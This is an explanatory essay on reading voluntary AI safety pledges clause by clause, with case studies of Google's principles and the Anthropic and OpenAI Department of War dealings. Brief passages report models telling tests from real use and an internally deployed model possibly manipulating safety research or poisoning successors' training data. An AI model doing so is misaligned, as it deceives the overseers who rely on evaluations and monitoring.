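# How to read a voluntary AI safety pledge: what it rules out, what it leaves to the company, and what it omits

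## What a voluntary AI pledge is

A voluntary AI pledge is a published promise about AI safety that a company makes without any law requiring it. Google published an early one in 2018. Since 2023, most companies that build the most capable AI models have made at least one, and several governments have helped bring about these pledges. Companies promise, for example, to test a model for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft, or refuse to build it for certain purposes. Laws have begun to address some of the same issues, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped prepare, found that most initiatives for managing AI risk remained voluntary.

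These documents go by many names, such as "commitments", "principles", "framework" and "code", but the name is a poor guide to the contents. It is more useful to know who wrote the document, who signed it and who can change it.

### Four kinds of document

An accord is a pledge that several companies sign jointly, usually with a government. The White House announced one in July 2023 with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The official fact sheet, archived online by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight promises, including security testing before release and public reports on what each system can and cannot do. No single signatory can rewrite the shared text. A change of government does not necessarily cancel it either. A later administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but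 nobody undid the companies' commitments (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025).

A signatory can change how it carries out the pledge. Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The wording in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) expressly allows their approaches to "evolve in the future", provided that they give their reasons in public updates.

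The Seoul signatories also each promised to publish a safety framework, a document that describes which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A framework usually sets thresholds, which are levels of ability or risk that trigger a promised action. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is one such framework. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. The company writes the framework, decides which of its models it covers, and can amend it without asking anyone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of current AI governance schemes, treats this freedom to revise as one of the main weaknesses of voluntary commitments.

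A list of prohibited uses also comes from one company, which can change it alone, but it covers what AI is used for, whereas a framework covers what a model can do. In June 2018 Google named several applications of AI that it would not pursue, including weapons. Some lists bind the company that wrote them, as Google's did, while others bind only the customers who use its models, so a reader should check whom a list binds.

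The fourth kind is an official code that companies may choose to sign. The European Union has one for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. A company can sign part of it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while Meta declined to sign any of it (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Office reviews the code at least every two years, invites signatories to sign any new version, and lets them withdraw at any time. The code is a borderline case of a voluntary pledge, because a company that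 doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it does.

### The stages of a model's life

A promise usually applies to a particular stage in a model's life, and it matters a lot which one. During training, developers feed the model enormous quantities of text, images or sound and adjust its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Bengio and colleagues say the first phase of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second phase, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding it for desirable answers. They typically alternate between refining and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so there is no clear line between training and testing.

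Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, before or without releasing it, and outsiders see little of it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that an internally deployed model could manipulate safety research or poison its successors' training data if its aims were wrong or someone had tampered with it.

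Writers also disagree about what counts as "internal deployment", and the definition affects which models a pledge covers. Earlier writers reserved the term for systems available only to the company that developed them. Charnock and colleagues instead count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or the maintenance of core systems, even if the public can use the same model. If staff keep using a model for such work after its release, a promise about internally deployed models still covers it under the newer definition but not under the older one.

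Release means making the model available to others. The company may run it on its own servers and sell access, or it may publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it can do little to take the model back. Monitoring after release means looking for problems that testing missed. The EU code's chapter on safety and security (available in English as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) gives examples such as collecting users' feedback, paying people who find flaws, and watching public forums and software repositories for signs of misuse.

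The pledges already mentioned cover different stages of an AI system's life. In July 2023, companies promised to test systems before release, so a company could use an untested model internally for months without breaking its promise. The Seoul signatories also promised to assess risks before deployment, but they promised to do so before and during training only "as appropriate". Signatories of the EU code promise to assess risk continuously, from development until well after release.

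### Frontier models, safeguards and outside checks

Many pledges apply only to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, though each pledge has its own definition. The Seoul commitments' definition covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed figure for size or computing power, and treats the boundary as moving with the technology. The AI Act relies partly on a numerical threshold and presumes that a model belongs in the strictest category if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

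Each approach has a drawback. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model passes a numerical threshold, but a fixed number becomes outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 mark within a few years. A comparative definition keeps up with the field, but somebody, in practice often the company, has to judge whether a given model still counts. A model can also fall out of scope because competitors have overtaken it, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

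A safeguard is any measure that makes a model less likely to cause harm. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or limit early access to customers they have vetted.

A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, that bears on such harm. Some evaluations are sets of questions. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Other studies compare how well people manage a harmful task with and without the model's help. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so an evaluation can miss a dangerous ability, and a reassuring result is weaker evidence than it may look. A promise to evaluate commits a company only to running the tests, so a reader still has to ask what the company will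 do about the results.

An external auditor is a person or organisation outside the company that checks whether its controls work. The term overlaps with "external evaluator", which more often means someone who tests the model itself. In one case described by Charnock and colleagues, David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An audit's value depends on who picks the auditor and what the auditor is allowed to see. Six companies promised external audits in the White House accord of September 2026, but the accord left the choice of auditor open, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

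### Three outcomes of a reading

Suppose a restaurant prints two sentences at the bottom of its menu: "We never use peanuts in our kitchen. If you tell us about any other allergy, we will take reasonable care with your order."

The first sentence of the restaurant's pledge rules out stirring peanut butter into a sauce, whatever the cook's reason. The second sentence applies to a guest who cannot eat shellfish, but it lets the restaurant decide what counts as reasonable care, which could mean keeping a separate fryer or wiping down a knife. Neither sentence covers the restaurant's Saturday market stall, which sells food from a different kitchen, so the pledge does not rule out peanuts there.

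Each of these outcomes applies to a particular act or matter, so one short promise can produce all three. "Not covered" means only that the promise does not apply. The stall may well be free of peanuts, and food law applies to it in any case, but a guest who falls ill there cannot complain that the restaurant broke the promise on its menu.

A reader can apply the breach test to a sentence by naming a specific act that would break it and that the restaurant might want to do. Using peanut butter would break the first sentence, and the restaurant might want to use it because it is cheap and popular. A breach of the second sentence is harder to name because that sentence forbids little. Ignoring the guest's warning entirely would surely count, but almost any precaution could pass as reasonable.

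Asking what a promise forbids is more precise than asking whether it is a good promise, because people can settle the answer by looking at the words. Two guests deciding whether the menu's promise is good have to weigh the owner's sincerity, the danger of peanuts and the habits of other restaurants, and if they disagree, they may never find out who is right. If they ask what the promise forbids, each has to name an act that it rules out, and they can check that against the menu.

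When Wang and colleagues scored companies against the 2023 White House commitments, the text gave them no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they had to break its eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions of their own. One promise was to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse and harm. It is hard to say what would break this promise, since a company that halved the team could reply that the remaining staff had more authority than before. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

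Knowing what a pledge rules out makes it easier to judge whether the pledge is worth having, but does not settle the matter. A promise to share information about attacks on AI systems may do real good even though few actions would break it. A strict prohibition may achieve little if no company wanted to do what it forbids.

### Why governments and companies use voluntary texts

One reason governments seek voluntary pledges is that formal rules take longer. In July 2023 the White House announced promises that AI companies had agreed to take up immediately, while officials were still working on an executive order and hoping for legislation. The companies said they intended to keep to them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Even the EU's code, which only fills in the details of a law already passed, took nine months to draft.

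Voluntary pledges also let companies try different approaches, which matters when nobody is sure what works. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that prove ineffective, while those that wait may leave the public exposed. A company can replace a poor test in its own framework much faster than a parliament can amend a law. Wang and colleagues add that companies under a voluntary scheme can pursue aims other than limiting their legal risk.

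Supporters also see an advantage in companies under different legal systems being able to agree to the same text. The Seoul signatories included companies from the United States, Canada, France, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and China, and no single legislature could have imposed that text on all of them.

The main worry is that companies can appear to act by signing a pledge without changing what they do. Voluntary measures carry no penalties, and often nobody is responsible for checking compliance. Wang and colleagues observe that a company can claim to take part and then do only some of what it promised, or do it in ways that outsiders cannot verify. In an early British case, four major developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI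 Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to. This is a single press report from about six months after the summit, and it is better evidence of delay than of bad faith.

Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that relaxes its standards gives its rivals a commercial reason to do the same. Even willing companies may struggle to keep promises that require the whole industry to act together.

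A pledge can also give the appearance of change without changing anything, when a company promises what it was already doing. Penalties would not help there, because the company has not broken its promise. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether they have done anything they would not have done anyway. Defenders of voluntary pledges can reply that a habit is harder to drop quietly once a company has put it in writing. Charnock and colleagues make a similar argument for disclosure, which leaves a record that others can use to check later conduct. The defenders' reply has some force, provided the wording is specific enough for an outsider to notice when the company stops.

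## How to take a pledge apart clause by clause

The procedure below shows whether a pledge's wording is specific enough to check. A reader can use it on a one-page accord or a long safety framework, in this order:

1. Find the official text and write down its date.
2. Split it into clauses.
3. For each clause, record who acts, the operative verb, the act, the scope, the trigger, the standard, the deadline, the evidence owed, the exceptions and the consequence of failure.
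4. Apply the breach test.
5. Look for subjects that the whole text omits.

Much of this method comes from people in other fields who had the same problem. Political scientists wanted to compare rules, internet engineers needed everyone to read a standard the same way, and US officials had to write agreements that foreign investors could not quietly ignore.

### Finding the text and splitting it

A reader needs the text the company published or signed, because a press release or news story can easily turn "aim to" into "will". A company can replace its own framework whenever it likes, so it is worth noting the date and saving a copy. The date also matters because a promise made in March has little bearing on a release the previous January. Annexes, footnotes and definitions count as part of the text, and a linked page needs its own date if the company can edit it separately.

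A clause is the smallest part of a pledge that can be kept or broken on its own, so one sentence often contains several. For example, a company might write, "We will test our models for dangerous abilities, share what we learn with governments and keep investing in safety research." It could do any one of these things and neglect the others. The clauses also differ in strength. The third is weak because any spending on safety research, even one dollar a year, would satisfy it.

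Some sentences in a pledge promise nothing. Readers can set aside a preamble about the benefits of AI. Definitions also promise nothing, but they need more care. The definition of "frontier model", for example, determines which models all the other clauses cover.

### The parts of a clause

Most of the items to record go back to a scheme that Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), proposed for analysing the rules, norms and habits that people live by. They divided such statements into five parts:

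- the attributes, meaning whom the statement applies to;
- the deontic, meaning "may", "must" or "must not";
- the aim, meaning the action or outcome itself (which has nothing to do with the "aim" in "we aim to");
- the conditions, meaning when, where and how the statement applies;
- the "or else", meaning the penalty for not complying.

A statement's type depends on which parts it contains. "Developers test new models before release" has no deontic (a word such as "must") and no penalty, so Crawford and Ostrom would class it as a shared strategy, something people do because it suits them while others do the same. "Developers must test new models before release" is a norm. It becomes a rule if it adds "or else the regulator will fine their company" and somebody has the job of watching for breaches and imposing the penalty.

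Company documents often contain sentences like "We test our models before release." This describes a practice, so a company that stopped testing next year could reply that the sentence was true when written. The context may still turn such a sentence into a promise. "We never use peanuts in our kitchen" has the same form, but guests rightly rely on it when a restaurant prints it on the menu for them. A heading such as "Our commitments" has a similar effect.

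Even a firmly worded voluntary pledge is usually a norm in this scheme, because it contains no penalty. A missing "or else" therefore doesn't distinguish a weak pledge from a strong one.

The ten items in the procedure mostly subdivide the five parts. Scope, trigger, deadline and exceptions are all conditions, but they deserve separate entries because a drafter can weaken any of them without changing the others. Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues were the first to try applying the grammar to legislation, using two US laws. They concluded that it could produce reliable data but described difficulties in applying it. A later version, published as a book by Palgrave, also handles statements that define or create something, so it can cover the definitions in pledges.

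### The operative verb

Internet engineers have an unusually clear convention for how binding a verb is. They publish standards in a series called Requests for Comments (RFCs), and products from different makers may not work together if the makers disagree about which instructions are compulsory. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines the main words. "Must" marks an absolute requirement. "Should" means that there may be valid reasons to ignore an instruction in particular circumstances, but that people have to understand and weigh the full implications first. "May" marks something optional.

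The force of these words also depends on the document they appear in. A "will" in a voluntary pledge binds a company only while it stands by the pledge, just as a "must" in a voluntary standard is absolute only for those who follow the standard.

Bradner asks writers to use "must" sparingly, only for what systems need to work together or to limit harm, and not to impose one method when another would achieve the same result. This supports some loosely worded pledges, since a text with three firm promises about serious dangers may be better drafted than one with thirty about procedure.

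When a pledge does not define its verbs, the reader has to rank them by how firmly they commit the company. "Will", "shall" and "must" commit it to doing something. "Aim to", "seek to" and "endeavour to" commit it only to trying. "Should" expresses a view of what would be right, "may" leaves the company free to act or not, and "believe" or "recognise" reports an opinion. "Will" can also introduce a prediction, as in "AI will transform medicine", so the reader has to check which meaning applies.

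Not everyone gives "should" the weight that Bradner does. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* says that government lawyers would immediately strike "believe" and "should" as unfalsifiable from the kind of agreement its writer's team negotiated for the US committee that vets foreign investment. That is right about a "should" on its own. But if a company also promises to publish its reasons whenever it departs from a "should", outsiders can check for those reasons, and a departure without them is a breach.

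### Who decides what a vague word means

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) rates international agreements on three scales. Obligation is how strongly a commitment legally binds the parties. Precision is how unambiguously the rules define the conduct they require, authorise or forbid. Delegation is how much authority the parties give outsiders to interpret and apply the rules.

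An agreement can score high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty that bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, yet it gives outsiders almost no authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act on security and cooperation in Europe was explicitly non-binding but moderately precise. A voluntary AI pledge starts near the bottom of the scale for obligation, but it can and should still be precise.

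The scale of precision runs from rules that leave only narrow questions of interpretation to provisions so vague that nobody can tell whether conduct complies. Just above the bottom are standards, which get their meaning only when someone applies them to a particular situation. "Do not drive recklessly" is a standard, while "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is a rule. Standards work well in national law because courts gradually make them more precise by applying them to case after case. Courts and agencies do much less of this in international relations, where, as Abbott and colleagues observe, the parties a vague norm governs usually interpret it themselves.

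The word "appropriate" in an AI company's pledge leaves a matter to the company only because nobody else has the authority to decide what is appropriate. If the pledge gave that authority to an outside body, the word would be just as vague, but the company would no longer decide what it meant. It helps to write next to each vague term who interprets it.

Abbott and colleagues also describe several ways to soften a commitment that looks firm. The UN climate convention requires countries to act on greenhouse gases, but only after considering their own development priorities. The International Monetary Fund's articles oblige members to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies. Most arms control agreements let a state withdraw if, in its own judgment, extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, so other countries can do little more than complain. Drafters still intended that clause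 as a restraint, because without it a state might have claimed an unconditional right to leave.

All of these have counterparts in AI pledges. A company may promise to act after "taking into account" a list of factors, to make "reasonable efforts", or to honor a commitment unless circumstances change. In the last case, the reader should note who decides whether circumstances have changed.

### Whether anyone could check

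Crawford and Ostrom's five parts include no separate entry for evidence, and outsiders may be unable to check even a precise promise. US law on foreign investment addresses this problem. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks. It can allow a risky deal if the parties accept certain conditions, usually in a mitigation agreement. Federal law permits such an agreement only if the committee determines that it resolves the security concerns. In deciding this, the committee must consider whether the terms are reasonably calculated to be effective, to allow verification of compliance, and to enable monitoring and enforcement.

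A reader can ask the same questions about any clause in an AI pledge. Would the danger be smaller if the company kept this promise exactly? How could an outsider find out whether it had? Who is checking, and what could they do about a breach? The breach test doesn't measure effectiveness, so a clause can pass it by forbidding something harmless.

The law also requires the committee to have a monitoring plan for each mitigation agreement. The plan must set out who is mainly responsible for monitoring, how and how often they will check, whether an independent body will carry out the reviews, and what will happen if the parties do not cooperate. If the parties hire an outside monitor, the committee must make sure that the monitor owes them no fiduciary duty (a legal duty to put their interests first). CFIUS lists on-site inspections and reports from third-party auditors among its monitoring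 methods. If someone breaks an agreement, the committee can impose penalties, ask a court to step in, or require the parties to notify it of new deals for the next five years.

A company cannot appoint its own regulator, but it can name a monitor, let the monitor publish its findings, and announce in advance what it will do if it breaks the pledge. If it has done none of this, the reader has nothing to enter under evidence and consequence.

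Legal backing does not guarantee enforcement either. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that CFIUS had no documented committee-wide process for deciding on enforcement, which officials said had led to problems in responding to some violations. Officials also decide how much to check compliance, and could reduce the checks as easily as increase them. In September 2023 a Treasury official told companies to expect more compliance checks and site visits, according to MLex (2026).

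### One clause, written twice

The following clause is invented, though its vocabulary is common enough: "We aim to conduct appropriate testing before major releases." Here is a strict version, also invented:

> From 1 March 2027, the company will run every test in Annex A on each new or updated general-purpose model before anyone outside the company, or more than 100 people inside it, can use that version. If a result exceeds the limit in Annex A, the company will not allow such use until a repeat of the test gives a result below the limit. The company will publish all results within 30 days of the first such use. If it breaks any part of this promise, it will publish an account of the failure within 7 days of discovering it.

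Suppose that Annex A is a published list of tests for dangerous abilities, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, with a numerical limit for each. The rewrite takes four sentences because the company could break each part separately. The entries for the two versions look like this:

| Item | Weak version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "We" | The company |
| Operative verb | "Aim to" | "Will" and "will not" |
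| Act | Testing | Testing, withholding access after a bad result, publishing |
| Scope | "Major" releases | All new or updated general-purpose models from 1 March 2027 |
| Trigger | A major release | Use by any outsider or by more than 100 insiders |
| Standard | "Appropriate" | The tests and limits in Annex A |
| Deadline | Before release | Before use for tests, 30 days for results, 7 days for admitting a failure |
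| Evidence owed | None | All test results |
| Exceptions | None, but "aim to" does the same work | None |
| Consequence of failure | None | A public account of the failure |

The next step is the breach test. The reader lists acts that the company might commit to save money or to release a model before a rival does, then looks for the best defence of each act that the clause's wording allows. If that defence is reasonable, the clause leaves the matter to the company; otherwise, it rules the act out.

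Here are eight acts a hypothetical company might consider. Its flagship is its most capable new model, and every act takes place after 1 March 2027.

| What the company does | Weak version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Decides from the start not to test its flagship, then releases it | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Plans to test the flagship, runs out of time and releases it untested | Left to the company | Ruled out |
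| Tests the flagship for rude answers but not for help with cyberattacks, then releases it | Left to the company | Ruled out |
| Releases an untested update that it describes as minor | Left to the company | Ruled out |
| Lets 2,000 employees use an untested model for six months | Not covered | Ruled out |
| Releases the flagship the day after a test result exceeds the company's own limit | Not covered | Ruled out |
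| Publishes only the favourable results | Not covered | Ruled out |
| Loosens a limit the day before release so that the flagship passes | Not covered | Not covered |

The strict version forbids seven of the eight acts, and the weak version forbids one. A breach of that one would be hard to prove, because only internal records could show that the company never meant to test. In the next three rows, the company can defend itself by pointing to the words "aim to", "appropriate" and "major" respectively. The weak version covers only testing before release, so it does not restrict internal use, the response to a bad result, or publication.

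The strict version fails on the last act because it doesn't cover changes to Annex A. Another clause could fix this by requiring 60 days' public notice of any change and keeping the old limits for models already in testing.

These counts apply only to the eight acts listed. Both versions would have scored zero on a list about the theft of model weights. To compare two real pledges, a reader should use the same list for both and write it before reading either, since it is easy to choose acts that make one pledge look good.

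A company might also have sound reasons to refuse the strict version. Under that version, it would have to hold back a model that failed an outdated test, possibly while a competitor released a similar one.

### What the whole text omits

No amount of attention to individual clauses will reveal one that is missing, so the last step is to go through a fixed list of subjects and note which ones the pledge leaves out:

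- Life stages. Does any clause apply during training, to internal deployment, at release, and after release?
- Risk types. Does the pledge deal with deliberate misuse, with models that behave in ways nobody intended, with theft of the weights, and with wider effects on society such as lost jobs?
- Actors. Does it bind subsidiaries, contractors and business partners, or only the company that signed? Do governments or customers promise anything in return?
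- Publication. What will the company publish and when, what may it hold back, and does anyone outside see the full version?
- Amendment. Who can change the text, how much notice must they give, and do old promises still apply to models already in use?
- Exit. Can the company withdraw, does the pledge expire, and what happens to it if someone buys the company?

People easily forget to check whether a pledge would survive a sale of the company and how it can be changed or ended. The US law on foreign investment covers both points for mitigation agreements. These agreements bind successors, so selling the business does not normally end them. Officials must also review them periodically and amend or end those that a threat no longer justifies. The power to amend is therefore not a flaw in itself, but it matters who holds it and whether outsiders learn of a change before it takes effect.

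Checked against this list, the strict testing clause leaves most of the subject uncovered if it stands alone. It covers internal use and release, but not training or the period between release and the company's next update to the model. It binds one company, deals only with the risks in Annex A, and has no provision for amendment or exit.

Some omissions are harmless. A short accord on protecting model weights, for example, doesn't need to discuss employment. The checklist is most useful when a pledge's title or announcement suggests a wider subject than its clauses cover.

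### Objections to reading this way

Someone who reads a pledge only for what it forbids may overlook the reasons people keep promises. Abbott and colleagues point out that states comply with rules for many reasons besides the rules' legal status, including concern for their own reputation and the expectation that others will comply too. Even non-binding declarations can gradually change what governments do and what others expect of them. Good faith also matters to officials with strong legal powers. The US Department of Justice, which helps negotiate mitigation agreements, says a deal is possible only with a party it can trust, and that monitoring can't replace trust.

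Where the wording of a pledge allows two readings, its stated purpose is a good reason to prefer one of them, but not a reason to add a promise the company didn't make. Reputation also depends on wording more than the objection implies. A company loses face when critics can show that it broke its word, but if it promised "appropriate" testing, the argument will be about what "appropriate" meant. Readers can judge a company's good faith by its conduct. A vague pledge from a conscientious company may well achieve more than a strict one from a careless company, and the breach test doesn't show which kind of company made the pledge.

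A precise clause can change behaviour less than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour less than usual. The instruction "drive slowly" would bring them down to 40, while a speed limit of 55 would change nothing. Exact wording can also create loopholes. According to an article on JD Supra, a site that publishes articles by law and consulting firms, mitigation agreements sometimes use broad terms on purpose, so that a company does not accidentally escape them when it later grows or reorganises.

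The strict testing clause has loopholes of this kind. If a test gives erratic results, the company could repeat it until one result fell below the limit. It could also let thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) use an untested model internally, since the clause counts only people.

The breach test can expose such gaps if the reader includes likely workarounds among the acts. Drafters can close them by pairing a specific ban with a general one. The Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community, prohibited agreements to fix prices and, more broadly, agreements whose object or effect was to distort competition. It also gave a court the authority to apply the broad ban. Broad wording is much less useful without an outside interpreter. The JD Supra article also mentions agreements that measure cybersecurity against an "industry standard",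 which lets the company choose a reasonable standard that suits its business.

Loose wording is easier to justify when nobody yet knows which measures work. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, found that states, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements, and that different forms suit different circumstances. Abbott and colleagues describe imprecise rules combined with strong delegation as a common and effective response to uncertainty. AI tests go out of date quickly, which is a good reason not to fix a list of them for years, but it doesn't follow that the company alone should choose the replacements.

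A pledge may also omit a matter because another document covers it. A joint accord can leave the details to each company's safety framework, and a framework may skip data protection because the law already deals with it. Before drawing conclusions from a gap, a reader should check the relevant laws and the company's other policies, customer terms and any published contracts.

However, the other document has to supply what the pledge leaves out. It should apply to the same models over the same period, and the reader should note who can change it. If the pledge relies on it for an essential part, as the strict clause relies on Annex A, whoever edits that document can change the promise. An unpublished internal policy may influence what staff do, but outsiders cannot apply the breach test to it. Sometimes two documents refer to each other. If an accord requires testing "in line with each company's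 framework" and the framework promises testing "in line with our public commitments", neither contains a standard.

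## 2018 to 2026: lists of uses a company will not allow

A list of refused uses is the simplest kind of pledge to read because each entry names something the company will not do. But a single adjective can greatly narrow what an entry rules out.

### Google's list of 2018

Google wrote its list after a dispute with its staff over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to help analysts review huge amounts of surveillance video. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *Google publishes ethical code for AI following Project Maven fallout*, employees asked for a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Google chose not to renew the contract, and in June 2018 it published AI principles that it called "concrete standards". It named four areas in which it would not "design or deploy" AI.

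The entry on weapons was narrower than what the staff had asked for. It covered "weapons or other technologies" if their "principal purpose or implementation" was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Each phrase affects what the entry forbids:

- "Design or deploy" covers making AI for a weapon and putting it into use. It is less clear about selling a general-purpose tool to a customer who then builds the weapon. Elsewhere in the principles, Google treated the difference between general tools and custom work as one factor to weigh.
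- "Principal purpose" lets through technology that injures people only as a secondary use. "Or implementation" brings some of it back, since people may use a tool mainly for something its designers never planned.
- "Directly facilitate" would catch software that picks human targets, but probably not software that schedules ammunition deliveries.
- "Injury to people" leaves out systems meant to damage equipment, such as a cyberattack on a radar station.

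It is also unclear whether these qualifiers apply to weapons or only to "other technologies". Fortune (2018) assumed that they apply to weapons, and complained that nobody could tell which weapons Google meant. If they apply only to "other technologies", Google refused all weapons. Google's statement a few lines later that "we are not developing AI for use in weapons" favours this second reading, but it only describes what Google was doing at the time.

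The entry still passes the breach test. Google would clearly have broken it by designing software to guide missiles at enemy soldiers. It could still build software that finds people in drone footage for search and rescue, which was on its list of military work it would continue, even though the two systems might share much of their code. Project Maven fell between these cases, because whether labelling objects in a video "directly" facilitates injury depends on what officers do with the labels.

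The surveillance entry ruled out "technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Its scope depends almost entirely on the last four words, but Google didn't say which norms it meant or who would decide whether a practice violated them. Fortune pointed out that the United States was rewriting many norms at the time. A norm can be stricter than a country's law, since most other countries may find a legal practice unacceptable, or looser, because a government can call a practice accepted if enough other governments do it.

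A system for tracking members of a religious minority so police could arrest them for worshipping would violate this entry on any plausible reading, but helping police search one suspect's phone under a judge's warrant would not. Countries disagree about scanning every face in a railway station, so the entry left Google to decide whether to allow it.

The other two entries concerned AI likely to cause overall harm and AI whose purpose violated widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google allowed itself to proceed with the first kind wherever it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", so although this sounds like the broadest ban on the list, it is hard to name an act that would plainly break it.

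### Google removes the list

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with three "tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It also dropped the list of uses it would refuse. In place of the list, Google promised in *Responsible AI* to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweighed the risks. The new principles also promised "appropriate human oversight", according to Quartz.

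Two ideas from the old list therefore survived, but the specific entries on weapons and surveillance did not. For example, Google ruled out guidance software for a lawful missile in 2018, but from February 2025 the company could decide for itself whether to allow it.

Google explained that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. It wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". These are reasons for doing more defence work, but they don't explain why Google removed the surveillance entry, which covered only surveillance that violated accepted norms. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson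 referred the agency to a blog post that did not mention the old promises.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, accused Google of breaking its promise. Its *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) cited a WIRED report that the new language was vague enough to allow military and surveillance uses.

Whether Google broke a promise depends on the easily missed line "this list may evolve", which ends the list in another copy of the 2018 text, Google's *AI Principles*. The line warned readers that entries could change, although many would not expect "evolve" to include deleting all of them. The text included no procedure for changes, so Google did not have to give notice, consult anyone, explain the change to each entry or keep the old limits for projects already under way. The bans were firm while they lasted, but the text did not oblige Google to keep them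 for any length of time. Google (2026) still describes its work as guided by the revised principles.

A company can change such a list more openly. In its usage policy, which binds its customers, Anthropic also warns that it will make updates. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a new version on 8 October, five weeks before it took effect, and the policy page links to the previous version, so outsiders can compare the two. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, the weapons section now expressly covers guidance software and the arming of drones, while Anthropic dropped a blanket ban on personalised voter targeting. Customers could not veto any of these changes, but they had time to prepare.

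### Anthropic and the Department of War

A customer bound by a restriction can also press the company to drop it. In January 2026 the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) asked Anthropic to allow use of its model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that these were in both its contract terms and safeguards built into the model.

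On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company's contracts with the department had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets.

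His reasons for the two restrictions differ. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle and argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current models were too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, so this restriction could end if the technology improves.

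The department gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to drop its objections. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use but wanted the models for all lawful purposes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the department also sent new contract wording, which Anthropic said had made "virtually no progress" on the two restrictions. After the deadline, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets it keep the company's products out of defence contracts, and told all federal agencies to stop using them.

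### The wording OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions. These are flat prohibitions, but the contract extracts OpenAI published on the same page are more qualified.

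They begin by allowing the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". On its own, that phrase rules out only what the law already forbids. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* gives an example that the blog considers currently legal, in which an AI reads every message in a large database and gives each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

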